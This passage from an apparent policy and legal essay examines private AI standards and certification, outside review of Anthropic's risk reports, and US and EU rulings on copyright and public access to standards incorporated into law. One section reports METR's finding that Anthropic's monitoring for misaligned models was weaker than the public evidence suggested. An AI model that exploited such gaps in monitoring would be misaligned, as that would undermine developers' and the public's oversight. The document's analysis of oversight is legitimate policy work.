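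AIUC issues the certificates and decides which firms may act as auditors. The first auditor was Schellman, an American firm. BSI, Britain's national standards body, now offers certification too (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). For ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, outside accreditation bodies approve the certifiers, and a separate international standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets out what they must be able to do.

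Outsiders know enough about AIUC-1's controls to criticise them. Zeltser points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so a company can choose which product to certify and which of its tools and data to include. He also warns that a company can satisfy some of the safety and society controls with documents alone. If the controls were secret, a customer might assume a certificate covered everything the company sold.

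AIUC also sells insurance for the agents it certifies. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that a company in all these roles has a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the company with the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes an insured loss.

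That incentive is real, but it applies only to harm that leads to a claim. If a recruitment agent rejects older applicants and none of them finds out why, AIUC pays nothing. A start-up may also care more about winning customers this year than about claims several years from now.

Conflicts of interest also arise outside insurance. Scale AI runs private AI tests and also sells training data. Truong and colleagues warn that its clients may gain an advantage because their training data resembles the tests, even if no test item leaks. Anyone judging a hidden test therefore needs to know what else its owner sells.

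### When only an evaluator sees the evidence

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models but leaves some material out of the public versions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of the August 2026 report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to report a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

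Examples missing from the public version of the report led those who saw them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have overestimated how well the monitoring worked, and couldn't have discovered the mistake.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic and says its conclusions stayed the same. The review shows that an outsider can learn something important from private evidence and tell the public, but in this case publication depended on Anthropic's permission.

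METR had much wider access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to say whether those conclusions depended on redacted material.

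The missing evidence mattered. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic called a speed-up of more than two plausible in the private version of the same report. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

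A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

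Byrne has the better argument. The need to keep information from competitors is a reason not to publish it, but doesn't justify refusing to show it to a committee in confidence. Anthropic could reasonably worry that a committee of politicians would leak it. A regulator with secure systems and a legal duty of confidentiality would be a safer recipient.

Others doubt that METR can stand in for the public at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has still published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. Its limited authority therefore seems a more serious concern than its honesty, since a voluntary evaluator can't force a company to show it a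 document.

### What a regulator could cite without publishing

A regulator should not rely on a secret requirement, because people cannot argue that a rule is too weak, or that a company has broken it, without knowing the rule. The pass mark is part of the requirement, since in law it determines who has complied. Truong and colleagues would keep scoring thresholds hidden, which may discourage gaming on a leaderboard but would leave part of a legal requirement secret.

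Test methods should normally be public too, so that statisticians and other experts can look for mistakes. A regulator could withhold steps that would teach someone to carry out an attack. It should still publish what the test measures and how often it gives the wrong result, and let independent experts with security clearance examine the withheld steps.

Test items can stay secret while they are in use. A regulator would need its own copy and could publish old items once the tester has replaced them. The tester should not sell training data or advice to the developers it tests. Developers should also have to report every official attempt. Truong and colleagues cite reports that Meta tried 27 versions of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and published only the strongest. A company that fails a hidden test needs a way to appeal, such as asking an independent expert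 to check the items it failed.

A developer can also keep some of its evidence private, provided that the regulator sees all of it. In the public version, the developer should describe what kind of material is missing, as SB 53 broadly requires for safety frameworks, and state whether it affects the conclusions. An outside reviewer also needs a guaranteed right to publish its conclusions, which METR did not have for its October review.

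A regulator that cited a whole private scheme such as AIUC-1 would need further safeguards. The scheme's owner could change the requirements every quarter, so the regulator could cite a dated edition and approve each update before it took legal effect. It could also require that an independent body accredit the auditors and that someone other than the insurer run the tests. It would also need a permanent licence to publish and use the requirements, in case the owner went bankrupt or was bought by a large AI developer.

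## Whether American law lets anyone own a standard that a law adopts

American courts have disagreed since 1980 about whether anyone can own the text of a private standard once a legislature adopts it, and the Congressional Research Service found in 2025 that they had still not reached a consensus.

People who copy adopted standards have won copyright cases on two grounds. Some judges have held that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law, so anyone may copy it for any purpose. Others have left the copyright in place but held that a particular defendant's copying was fair use. Under a fair use ruling, the next person who copies a standard has to show that their own use is fair too.

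### When a code becomes law

In *Banks v. Manchester* (1888), the US Supreme Court held that nobody can own the copyright in opinions that judges write as part of their job. In *Callaghan v. Myers*, it allowed copyright in the headnotes and summaries that private publishers add to those opinions. A building code doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a private organisation writes it and a legislature then makes it law.

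Massachusetts adopted most of a model building code under a licence from its publisher, BOCA. When a competitor printed its own edition, BOCA sued and won a preliminary injunction, which stops a defendant's conduct while a case is pending. A federal appeals court reversed the injunction in 1980. The judges suggested that anyone could copy the code, because people need to be able to find out what the law requires, but they did not rule definitively.

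The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held in *Veeck v. SBCCI* (2002) that model codes enter the public domain when they become law. Six judges dissented. Peter Veeck had posted the building code of two Texas towns on a non-commercial website, and the code's publisher had told him to stop.

The majority applied *Banks* because the code was now law, even though a private organisation had drafted it. It also relied on the rule that copyright does not protect facts. Once the towns had enacted the code, its exact wording was a fact about the law, and nobody could report that fact accurately in other words.

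The majority said the case concerned a code that its author had promoted for use as legislation, not laws that merely refer to an outside standard. That limit matters for AI because American AI laws that mention standards usually refer to them without enacting them as law.

### Two rulings that kept copyright alive

In *CCC v. Maclean Hunter* (1994), the Second Circuit, which covers New York, considered the *Red Book*, a guide to used-car prices that state law used to set minimum insurance payouts. The court refused to hold that this use put the guide in the public domain. It warned that such a rule might take private property without compensation, which the Constitution forbids. It also suggested that fair use might permit some non-commercial copying.

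*Practice Management v. AMA* (1997) concerned the American Medical Association's list of code numbers for medical procedures. A federal agency required doctors to use the codes to claim payment from public health programmes. A publisher of medical books asked the courts to declare that the list had lost its copyright. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused. It noted that non-profit standards bodies said they could not continue their work without copyright, and it saw no evidence that anyone had trouble obtaining the list.

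The conflict with *Veeck* is partly due to the different kinds of document involved. The car guide supplied prices and the medical list supplied a vocabulary, while the Texas code set rules that builders had to follow. But doctors also had to use the medical codes, so this difference does not fully explain the conflict.

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning also depends on people being able to get the text. A court applying that reasoning to a paywalled AI standard would have to decide whether a price of a few hundred dollars counts as trouble obtaining the text. It probably does not for a company, but it might for a rejected job applicant.

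### What the Supreme Court decided in 2020

*Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* concerned notes explaining Georgia's laws. LexisNexis, a private company, wrote them under a contract with a state commission, which held the copyright. LexisNexis got the exclusive right to sell the annotated code and had to put a version without the notes online for free. Public.Resource.Org posted the annotated version online, and the state sued.

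The Supreme Court ruled that judges and legislators cannot hold copyright in what they write as part of their official duties, whether or not the text is binding. It treated the commission as an arm of the legislature, so the notes counted as the legislature's work and nobody owned them, even though a company had drafted them.

Campaigners quote the court's remark that "no one can own the law". Standards bodies answer, as Kupferschmid does, that the rule covers only what officials write. The American National Standards Institute (2025) and others made the same argument in a brief in a later copyright case. Lower courts that have considered the point since 2020 have agreed with the standards bodies. But most still ruled for the people who copied the standards, mainly on fair use grounds.

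### Fair use and the 217 standards

A court that considers fair use weighs four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the work
- how much of the work the defendant copied
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

Courts have no formula for combining the fair use factors. They look especially for a "transformative" use, meaning one that serves a different purpose from the original instead of replacing it.

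ASTM and other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org in 2013 over standards it had posted for free download. The trial judge ruled for the plaintiffs in 2017, but the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed the ruling in 2018 and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider fair use more closely. The appeals court avoided deciding whether the public has a constitutional right to copy adopted standards. It said that some adopted standards "define one's legal obligations", while others are "mere references" with no direct legal effect.

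The trial judge then examined 217 standards. In 2022 she accepted the fair use defence for 184, including every standard that a law had incorporated word for word. She rejected it for 32 that differed from the text a law had incorporated, and accepted it in part for one. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit upheld the result for the 184. It stressed that Public.Resource.Org was a non-profit that published even outdated editions if they were still law. The judges thought free copies would probably reduce demand, but found the evidence of actual harm unclear.

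As the 32 failures show, a volunteer who posts the 2028 edition of an AI standard when the law names the 2027 edition may lose the defence, even if the project is public-spirited.

It was also unclear whether a company could rely on the same reasoning. The National Fire Protection Association, which already let people read its codes online for free, sued the company UpCodes in California. The judge refused to rule for UpCodes without a trial, calling its use at most "minimally transformative". She also noted that the two sides disagreed over whether all the copied text had become law, and that UpCodes had not shown that its use did no harm to the market. The case settled before trial.

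### ASTM v. UpCodes

UpCodes, founded in 2016, lets anyone with a free account read and copy building codes. It charges for extras such as bookmarks, annotation and AI tools. In April 2024 it began posting ASTM standards without a licence, including the ten that bind builders in Philadelphia. ASTM sued and asked for a preliminary injunction to make UpCodes take them down.

To get the injunction, ASTM had to show it was likely to win. The trial judge found that UpCodes would probably succeed with its fair use defence and refused the injunction in October 2024. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, agreed on 7 April 2026. Restrepo, who wrote the opinion, considered each of the four factors.

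**Purpose.** Restrepo reasoned that ASTM publishes standards to promote good engineering, while UpCodes publishes them to show what the law says. Restrepo based this distinction on how the UpCodes website works. Readers choose a city or state and see the edition that applies there, with any local amendments, and the site leaves out standards that no law has adopted. The court held that a word-for-word copy can be transformative, and that nobody can publish the law without copying it.

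The court contrasted this with the Internet Archive, an online library that lost a case over free digital copies of books. The Archive's copies served the same purpose as the originals, to let people read the books.

UpCodes is a business, but it charges users for its tools, not for the standards. The free standards may attract paying customers, though the evidence did not show how many. The court therefore gave little weight to UpCodes's commercial status and found that the first factor favoured UpCodes.

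**Nature of the work.** Technical standards are mostly factual, so copyright protects them less strongly than it protects novels. Their adoption as law weakened that protection further. Philadelphia had adopted ASTM's standards through another publisher's code, but ASTM did not explain why that should matter.

**Amount copied.** UpCodes copied all ten standards in full, including appendices and notes that are not mandatory. The court thought this reasonable because readers may need those parts to understand the rules. For example, one standard allows the wall of a steel pipe pile to be at most 12.5% thinner than its nominal thickness, and a table in a non-mandatory appendix gives the minimum thickness for each size.

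The court said UpCodes may not copy a whole standard just because a code mentions it. The wording of the reference determines how much of the standard becomes law, and therefore how much UpCodes may reasonably copy.

**Effect on the market.** Free copies can replace paid ones, and the court accepted that lost sales count against fair use. But ASTM had shown only that some people who viewed the standards on UpCodes were known subscribers or shared an email domain with one, not that any of them had cancelled. Nine of the ten standards were also out of date, and the court thought demand for old editions was probably weak.

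The court also weighed the benefit of public access to the law against the risk that lost income would stop ASTM from writing good standards. It lacked the evidence to judge that risk, so it called this factor equivocal. The other three factors favoured UpCodes.

### A preliminary win and its critics

The Third Circuit decided only that UpCodes was likely to win. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) labels the outcome a "preliminary finding", but news reports made it sound more final. Law360's *American Society for Testing and Materials v. UpCodes, Inc. et al*, for example, carries the headline "3rd Circ. Rules No Infringement In Posting Of Building Codes". The case continues in the trial court, where ASTM can bring evidence of cancelled subscriptions or lost sales.

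The Copyright Alliance argues that the court confused UpCodes' mission statement with what it does. A company can describe its mission however it likes, but builders use both websites to find out how to comply. The Alliance compares the point about old editions to saying that pirating a film does less harm once the film is a year or two old.

The complaint about the mission statement is weak, because the court relied on how UpCodes selects and presents the standards. The complaint about the market is stronger. The tenth standard was still current, so anyone who wanted it could get the same text from UpCodes for free or from ASTM for a fee. An engineer who needs the pile standard for a job in Philadelphia has little reason to care whether the website presents it as law.

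The Mass Law Blog, which covers copyright law, warned in 2023 that the D.C. Circuit's reasoning would spread from non-profits to businesses, and the Third Circuit's ruling proved it right. The blog also said the courts had underestimated the financial damage, but the evidence needed to judge that is still to come.

Another company soon tried to extend the ruling to AI training. ROSS Intelligence had used thousands of headnotes from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train an AI search tool for lawyers. At a hearing in June, its lawyer told the Third Circuit (2026) that the *UpCodes* decision required the judges to rule for ROSS.

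The court ruled against ROSS on 29 September. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. Restrepo was on that panel too. The Copyright Alliance had feared that *UpCodes* would excuse almost any copying in the name of public access, but this result suggests the court will not go that far.

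Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes the *UpCodes* decision to ASTM's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken over its market. If so, a standards body with better sales data could win a similar case. The Pro Codes Act might not prevent such disputes, because it would not rule out fair use.

### The Canadian electrical code

Canadian law gives standards bodies more protection than American law does. The Canadian Standards Association, a non-profit, sued Gordon Knight in Canada for selling his own version of its electrical code, which Canadian law had incorporated. The association won, and Knight moved his operations to Texas.

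The Canadian Standards Association sued Knight again in Texas and lost. The Fifth Circuit used Canadian law to decide whether the copyright was valid, which nobody disputed, and American law to decide whether Knight had infringed it. Under *Veeck*, he was free to copy a code that had become law. Knight could therefore sell the code in Texas, even though a Canadian court had stopped him from selling it in Canada.

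The code was law in Canada, not in Texas, so someone in Houston who posted the European AI standard EN 18286 could similarly argue that the EU had made it law. Their case would be harder than Knight's because EN 18286 is voluntary and following it brings only a presumption of conformity. Even if they won in Texas, they could still be sued in Europe.

### A mandatory AI standard

None of the American AI laws discussed earlier makes a private standard compulsory. Suppose a state passes a law requiring every AI agent sold to hospitals to comply with the hypothetical Agent Shutdown Standard, which its owner sells for $150. A patients' group posts the standard online, and the owner sues.

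In Texas, the group could argue under *Veeck* that the standard had lost its copyright, especially if its owner had lobbied for the law. In Pennsylvania or Washington, D.C., the group would probably rely on fair use, and would have a strong case if it posted the edition named in the law and presented it as law. In New York or California, older appeals court rulings support the owner's claim that the copyright survives, but the group could still argue fair use.

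How much the group could copy would depend on the statute. If the law required compliance with the whole standard, the group could probably post the explanatory notes too. If it required compliance only with clause 7, the group would be safer posting just that clause and whatever readers need to understand it. If clause 7 required developers to follow an ISO test method, the same reasoning could apply to that method, as it did to the ASTM standards named in the building code.

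The group's weakest point would be the effect on sales. UpCodes benefited because building laws often name old editions. A new AI law would probably name the edition on sale, so the free copy would compete directly with the paid one.

If the law kept naming that edition after the owner had updated the standard, the fair use defence would gradually strengthen. If it required the "most recent version", as Texas does with NIST's generative AI profile, the free copy would always compete with the current edition. Lawmakers might choose that wording to keep up with new attacks on AI agents, without realising that it could make the law harder to publish.

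### A standard named as a defence

Under Ohio's cybersecurity law, a business that follows the ISO/IEC 27000 standards may defeat a customer's lawsuit over stolen data, but the law does not require businesses to follow them.

A trial court in an earlier case against UpCodes proposed five questions for deciding whether a private code has become law:

- Did its author intend or encourage lawmakers to adopt it?
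- Does it govern public conduct comprehensively, as a general law does?
- Does it expressly regulate a broad area of private activity?
- Does it provide penalties for people who break it?
- Did the person who copied it publish it as part of the law?

The ISO standards would probably fail this test, because ISO wrote them for organisations around the world to adopt voluntarily and they contain no legal penalties. They would therefore probably remain under copyright.

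Fair use is harder to predict. The standards do not impose a legal duty in Ohio, but they can determine who wins a case, so they fall between the D.C. Circuit's two categories. The customer has a good argument for access, because she cannot show that the business failed to follow a standard she has not read. ISO could reply that the *Red Book* kept its copyright even though it also affected how much money people received.

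ISO could also point out that businesses can use NIST's free framework instead, but that does not help a customer in a dispute with a business that chose the ISO standard. A court might well let her lawyer or a non-profit publish the requirements at issue in her case. It would be less likely to let them post all the dozens of documents in the ISO/IEC 27000 family, because one business would rarely rely on all of them.

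Texas's AI law mostly avoids this problem because it names a NIST document, which anyone in the United States may copy. The problem would arise if a company relied on a paid document as "another recognised framework". Since the Texas law does not name that document, the argument for copying it would be weaker than in Ohio.

### A standard that companies only have to consider

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to explain how they use standards, but it doesn't name any. Because California has not adopted ISO/IEC 42001, fair use would probably not protect a website that posted the standard as "California AI law".

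Colorado's 2024 act, since replaced, named ISO/IEC 42001. This would have given campaigners a stronger case, because a lawyer arguing that a company's risk programme was unreasonable would have needed to quote the relevant parts of the standard. But a company could have followed NIST's framework instead, so the act's mention of the ISO/IEC standard was still close to a mere reference, which does not justify copying the whole standard.

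Naming a standard in a law can therefore make a legal difference even when nobody has to follow the standard. A legislature that wants the public to be able to copy a standard should say which edition and clauses matter and what legal effect they have. Vague wording gives companies flexibility but weakens the case for copying.

### Where the precedents run out

The cases on adopted standards all involve a text that a government decided to use, so they give little guidance for when a developer promises in its SB 53 framework to follow ISO/IEC 42001. It seems reasonable to argue that quoting the clauses the developer promised to follow is fair use, but extending that argument to posting the whole standard would be new.

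It is also unclear who would own a standard that a government paid a private laboratory to write. Under the *Georgia* ruling, a text written for a legislature can count as the legislature's own work. But the Supreme Court referred to judges and legislators, and a state AI regulator is neither. The contract should therefore give the public the right to copy the standard.

The *UpCodes* and Public.Resource.Org cases concerned websites that displayed standards for people to read. A company that turned a standard into compliance software, or trained an AI model on it, would use it differently. The company could argue, as UpCodes did, that it was helping people follow the law. But if customers bought its product instead of the standard, the standard's owner could cite the *ROSS* ruling.

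No court has decided whether a government must pay a standards body whose copyright ends when its work becomes law. Standards bodies have not sued governments over this. They would have to argue that they had lost the copyright they usually defend, and states have some immunity from copyright claims. Some judges also doubt that a body can claim a taking of its property after urging governments to adopt its work. Congress could avoid the question by letting governments or websites use adopted standards in return for a fixed royalty.

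The copyright rulings let people share text that they already have, but they do not require ISO to give its standards away or a private certifier to disclose its tests. Someone who obtained the text under a contract might also be sued for breaking its terms, even if copyright law allowed the copying.

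## Whether European law lets a standard with legal effect stay behind a paywall

UpCodes was sued in the United States for copying standards, whereas the main European cases began when campaigners asked a public authority to release a standard or to enforce a law that relied on one. Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to see documents held by EU institutions, and the European Commission keeps copies of harmonised standards. Much of the argument has therefore been about whether the Commission can refuse to release a standard because a private body sells it.

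The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has gradually ruled in favour of access, but it has not yet decided whether a standard with legal effect can have a private owner.

### How a private text became part of EU law

James Elliott Construction, an Irish company, built a youth centre in Dublin on a layer of crushed stone. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the building cracked. The company sued the supplier, and the dispute depended partly on a harmonised standard for that kind of stone. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret a text written by a private body.

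In October 2016 the court ruled that they could. Although CEN is not an EU institution, the court held that its standard was part of EU law because it put an EU law into practice and gave products that met it a presumption of conformity. The court also relied on the Commission's control over the process, including its duty to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

Nobody in the *James Elliott* case had asked for a free copy, and CEN went on selling its standards. But after the case it was harder to argue that a harmonised standard was simply a private product. The European Commission also told the European Ombudsman that it had moved its citations of standards from the Official Journal's series for notices to its series for legislation.

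### Three toy standards and a test for nickel

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, an Irish transparency group, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards. Three dealt with chemical hazards in toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth covered part of a test for nickel released from coated metal objects.

The Commission refused access under Regulation 1049/2001, which requires it to withhold a document if releasing it would harm someone's commercial interests, including their intellectual property, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment on 5 March 2024.

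Soroiu's Verfassungsblog article goes through the court's reasoning paragraph by paragraph. The judges first noted that the Commission requests a standard, decides what it must cover and by when, helps to pay for it, supervises the work and chooses whether to cite the result. Turning to the effects of citation, they noted that EU law made the nickel test compulsory. The toy standards were voluntary, but the court thought a company could find it "difficult, or even impossible" to prove compliance another way. It added that people needed the texts to check whether a product was lawful. Because the EU is founded on the rule of law, the court concluded that the public interest in reading the standards outweighed CEN's interest in selling them.

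The toy standards are the important part of the ruling for AI, because they are voluntary and the judges treated them the same as the compulsory nickel test. If the court had relied only on the nickel test, CEN could say that EN 18286 is voluntary and so falls outside the judgment.

Kanevskaia, in *Is it really all about the money?*, sums up the decision in a headline saying that harmonised standards "form part of EU law and should be freely accessible". The court's order was narrower. It annulled the Commission's refusal to release four documents, but did not tell the Commission to put thousands of others online. The campaigners had also argued that a standard that is part of the law cannot be copyrighted. The judges said they did not need to consider that argument because the campaigners had already won on the public interest.

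Laila Medina, the advocate general in the case, had wanted to go further. An advocate general is a member of the court who publishes an independent, non-binding opinion before the judges decide. In June 2023 Medina wrote that harmonised standards should appear in the Official Journal, so that people could know the law and authorities could enforce it. She also thought that the *James Elliott* ruling left room to treat the standards as the work of the EU's institutions, which would greatly weaken CEN's claim to own them. Her approach would let anyone look up EN 18286 next to the AI Act, instead of having to ask for it as they do under the judgment.

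Soroiu argues that the court implicitly agreed with Medina on both points. The judges repeated an earlier statement that a standard binds the general public only if the Official Journal has published it. Having to file a request is itself a burden on people who want to know the law. He adds that free access would mean little if CEN could still control copying.

His argument about publication has some force, but the one about copyright is weaker. Regulation 1049/2001 expressly leaves in place copyright rules that limit what people do with a document once they have it, so a court could give everyone access to every harmonised standard and still let CEN sue a company that sold copies.

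### What the cigarette case added

The earlier statement about publication came from a dispute over cigarettes. In 2018 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation asked the Netherlands' product safety authority to enforce the EU's limits on tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide. The limits are in a directive, but the methods for measuring emissions are in ISO standards, which the EU has never published in its Official Journal.

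The foundation thought the ISO method was too lenient on manufacturers. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air and dilute the smoke. A smoker's lips and fingers cover some of the holes, but the testing machine leaves them open, so a cigarette can pass the test and still give the smoker more tar than the limit allows.

The Court of Justice first ruled on the case in February 2022. It held that the unpublished ISO standards could not bind the public in general but could bind companies with access to the official text. A Rotterdam court concluded that the authority could not use the ISO method against the foundation, and that the method did not comply with the directive anyway. The authority and several tobacco companies appealed. The Dutch appeal court then asked the Court of Justice whether it mattered that the foundation had managed to read the standards.

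Nicholas Emiliou, the advocate general in this case, gave his opinion in September 2025. According to Génération Sans Tabac's *The CJEU questioned on the validity of cigarette emission measurements*, he thought that only certain companies, and not campaign groups, could ask for a different method.

On 21 April 2026 the judges also ruled against the foundation, but for a different reason. Everyone in the case had seen the official text, so the foundation could not use the lack of publication to demand a different measurement method. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), nevertheless puts the public's right to read the standards in the headline.

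Access to ISO standards that EU law makes mandatory must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest April 2026* (2026). The same four conditions appear in the formal answer to the Dutch court in the Court's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 21 April 2026* (2026), so they are part of the ruling itself.

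The court extended access beyond the companies that have to follow the standards. The foundation, which makes no cigarettes, was entitled to the text because it relied on an interest the directive protects, human health, and wanted the authorities to check whether manufacturers were complying. American law leaves open whether the "class of persons affected" by a standard includes the people it protects, but the European judges plainly included them in this case.

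When EU legislators impose duties through an international standard to protect people, the EU must bear the costs of creating access to the official version. According to the press release, this applies in particular if the standard is protected by intellectual property rights. Those costs could be as little as the price of running a website, or they could include a fee to ISO for lost sales. The second reading better explains the reference to intellectual property, since a website costs the same to run whether or not somebody owns the text.

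### Is it enough to let people ask?

CEN and CENELEC welcomed the April ruling. They noted that the judges had again said nothing about whether copyright exists, and concluded that the decision "leaves untouched the protection that copyright ensures". *New ruling in the case of ‘Free access to harmonised standards’*, an article from IBF Solutions, which sells machine-safety software, reports that the two organisations see no immediate duty to publish the standards in the Official Journal or to have EU institutions organise access. They consider the existing right to request documents, together with the national bodies' own arrangements, to be enough.

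CEN and CENELEC are right about copyright, and probably about the Official Journal too. If printing the text in the Journal were the only lawful way to give access to it, the foundation should have been able to argue that nobody had printed it there.

It is harder to accept that a right to request a standard is enough. Someone who files a request has to know which standard they need and wait for an official to answer, and then receives a single copy. That could count as free and non-discriminatory access, but "general" suggests that the text is already available to everyone. In an insider-trading judgment in the same digest, the court distinguished information that a person can get by asking from information that has reached an unlimited public at the same time. Insider-trading law requires the second for reasons specific to that field, so the judgment doesn't settle the question for standards.

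However, the court said that the guarantee of access means, among other things, that the public interest overrides a standards body's rights when somebody files a request for access. The most natural reading is that answering requests is the minimum, and that a standards body or the EU has to do more to make access general.

In the Netherlands, for example, practice was far from that in 2025. Zhou, Tissing and van den Oetelaar (2025), in *Copyright and Standards*, looked for harmonised standards on the website of NEN, the Dutch national body. A dedicated page listed about 150 free ones. Registered users could view a few hundred in total of an estimated 5,000, mostly in a read-only format. Most were still for sale, and the researchers couldn't find some at all. NEN told them it was working on the problem with the Commission and CENELEC.

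The researchers worked with Public.Resource.Org, which has an interest in the result, but anyone with a free account could repeat the search. The review came before the April 2026 ruling, so NEN may have added more standards since. Offering fewer than one standard in ten would not have met the court's test.

After the 2024 judgment, Schmalenberger asked the Commission for every harmonised standard, arguing that they are all part of EU law. The transparency site AsktheEU, where the request is posted as *Harmonised standards*, lists it as only partially successful. Public.Resource.Org has two more cases before the General Court (T-581/24 and T-53/25). The online repositories that the Commission proposed in October 2026 would make most of these requests unnecessary.

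### ISO and IEC's case against the Commission

On 27 September 2024 the Commission decided to release ISO and IEC standards to people who had requested them. In December the two organisations asked the General Court to annul the decision, in case T-631/24. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025) lists their three grounds.

The first argument is that the Commission misapplied the access regulation. ISO and IEC say the March 2024 judgment concerned only European harmonised standards, and that the Commission never weighed the public interest in releasing international ones. They add that disclosure would damage the EU's international relations, because World Trade Organization agreements protect intellectual property and rely on ISO and IEC standards to reduce barriers to trade. The point about international relations is shrewd because the regulation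 allows an overriding public interest to defeat a commercial objection, but not one based on harm to international relations.

Their second ground is the right to property. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows the authorities to take property in the public interest only if they pay fair compensation in good time, and ISO and IEC say they received none. They also call the decision disproportionate because the Commission was prepared to send the standards to anyone in the world, including people not subject to EU law.

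The third ground is procedural. The regulation requires an institution to consult the owner of a document before releasing it, unless it is already clear whether the document should be released. ISO and IEC say the Commission did not consult them.

The 2026 cigarette ruling has since weakened the first ground, because the court put access to ISO's own documents above ISO's intellectual property. But those documents were compulsory. Neither ruling alone covers an ISO text that reaches EU law through a voluntary European standard, but the 2024 ruling covers voluntary standards and the 2026 ruling covers ISO texts. Together they make a strong case for disclosure, though neither addresses the point about international relations.

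The same ruling supports ISO and IEC on compensation. If the EU must pay for access, particularly to protected texts, the Commission would struggle to argue that the owners should bear the whole loss. The objection to worldwide disclosure is also reasonable, because the right of access belongs to EU citizens and to people and companies based in the EU. The Commission could therefore refuse a request from a manufacturer in Brazil without denying anyone a legal right.

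ISO and IEC might gain very little by winning on the third ground. If the General Court annulled the decision for failure to consult, the Commission could consult them and release the same standards again. The case was still unresolved in December 2025, when Zhou and colleagues wrote that it might lead to new licensing arrangements. The dispute seems more likely to end that way than with a complete victory for either side.

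ISO and IEC could also refuse to let CEN and CENELEC offer European versions of their texts for citation, which could cause the split between European and international standards that Orgalim fears. The citation of EN 18286 in October 2026 is weak evidence of whether this will happen, because JTC 21 wrote that standard itself.

### Asking for EN 18286

In its reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission accepted that it has to disclose harmonised standards that are part of EU law. It said that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal publishes its reference, which had not yet happened for any AI Act standard. The Journal published the reference for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, so on the Commission's own account it now has to release that standard to people who are entitled to ask for it.

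The job applicant ranked near the bottom by CV-sorting software can therefore write to the Commission for a copy of the standard, without giving a reason. The Commission normally has 15 working days to answer and can extend that by another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, she can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the General Court or complain to the Ombudsman.

She should receive the clauses on data and the annex that links them to the Act, and she can use both in her dispute with the provider. She can't post the document online for other applicants, because CEN and CENELEC still claim the copyright. Each of those applicants would have to file their own request, which is a poor use of officials' time.

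If EN 18286 contains a normative reference to an ISO standard, she may need that text too. The cigarette directive named the ISO methods itself, whereas here the law would refer to the ISO text only through EN 18286. A similar gap between Philadelphia's ordinance and the ASTM standards did not sway the American judges in the *UpCodes* case. European judges would have good reason to agree, since a presumption of conformity is just as hard to check when the text she can't read is in the ISO standard as when it is in EN 18286 itself.

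She could lose one argument by getting the text. Without it, she might argue that the provider can't rely on EN 18286 against her because the Official Journal never published it. The foundation made a similar argument and failed because it had seen the official version. The comparison isn't exact, since the cigarette directive made the ISO methods compulsory, while EN 18286 only creates a presumption of conformity. She is probably still better off with the standard, because she can then argue that the provider didn't follow it.

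### The Ombudsman's inquiry into JTC 21

None of this gives anyone a right to see how JTC 21 wrote the standard. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission who employed JTC 21's experts, and requested the agendas and minutes of the working group that handles quality and risk management. The Commission answered in August that it did not have the information or the documents.

By then the group had complained to the European Ombudsman, on 16 July. It argued that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the process of writing them should be open too. It wanted four changes:

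- The Commission should publish the experts' affiliations.
- Consultants should declare which clients they represent.
- Minutes and working documents should be public.
- The Commission should do more to balance the interests on the committee.

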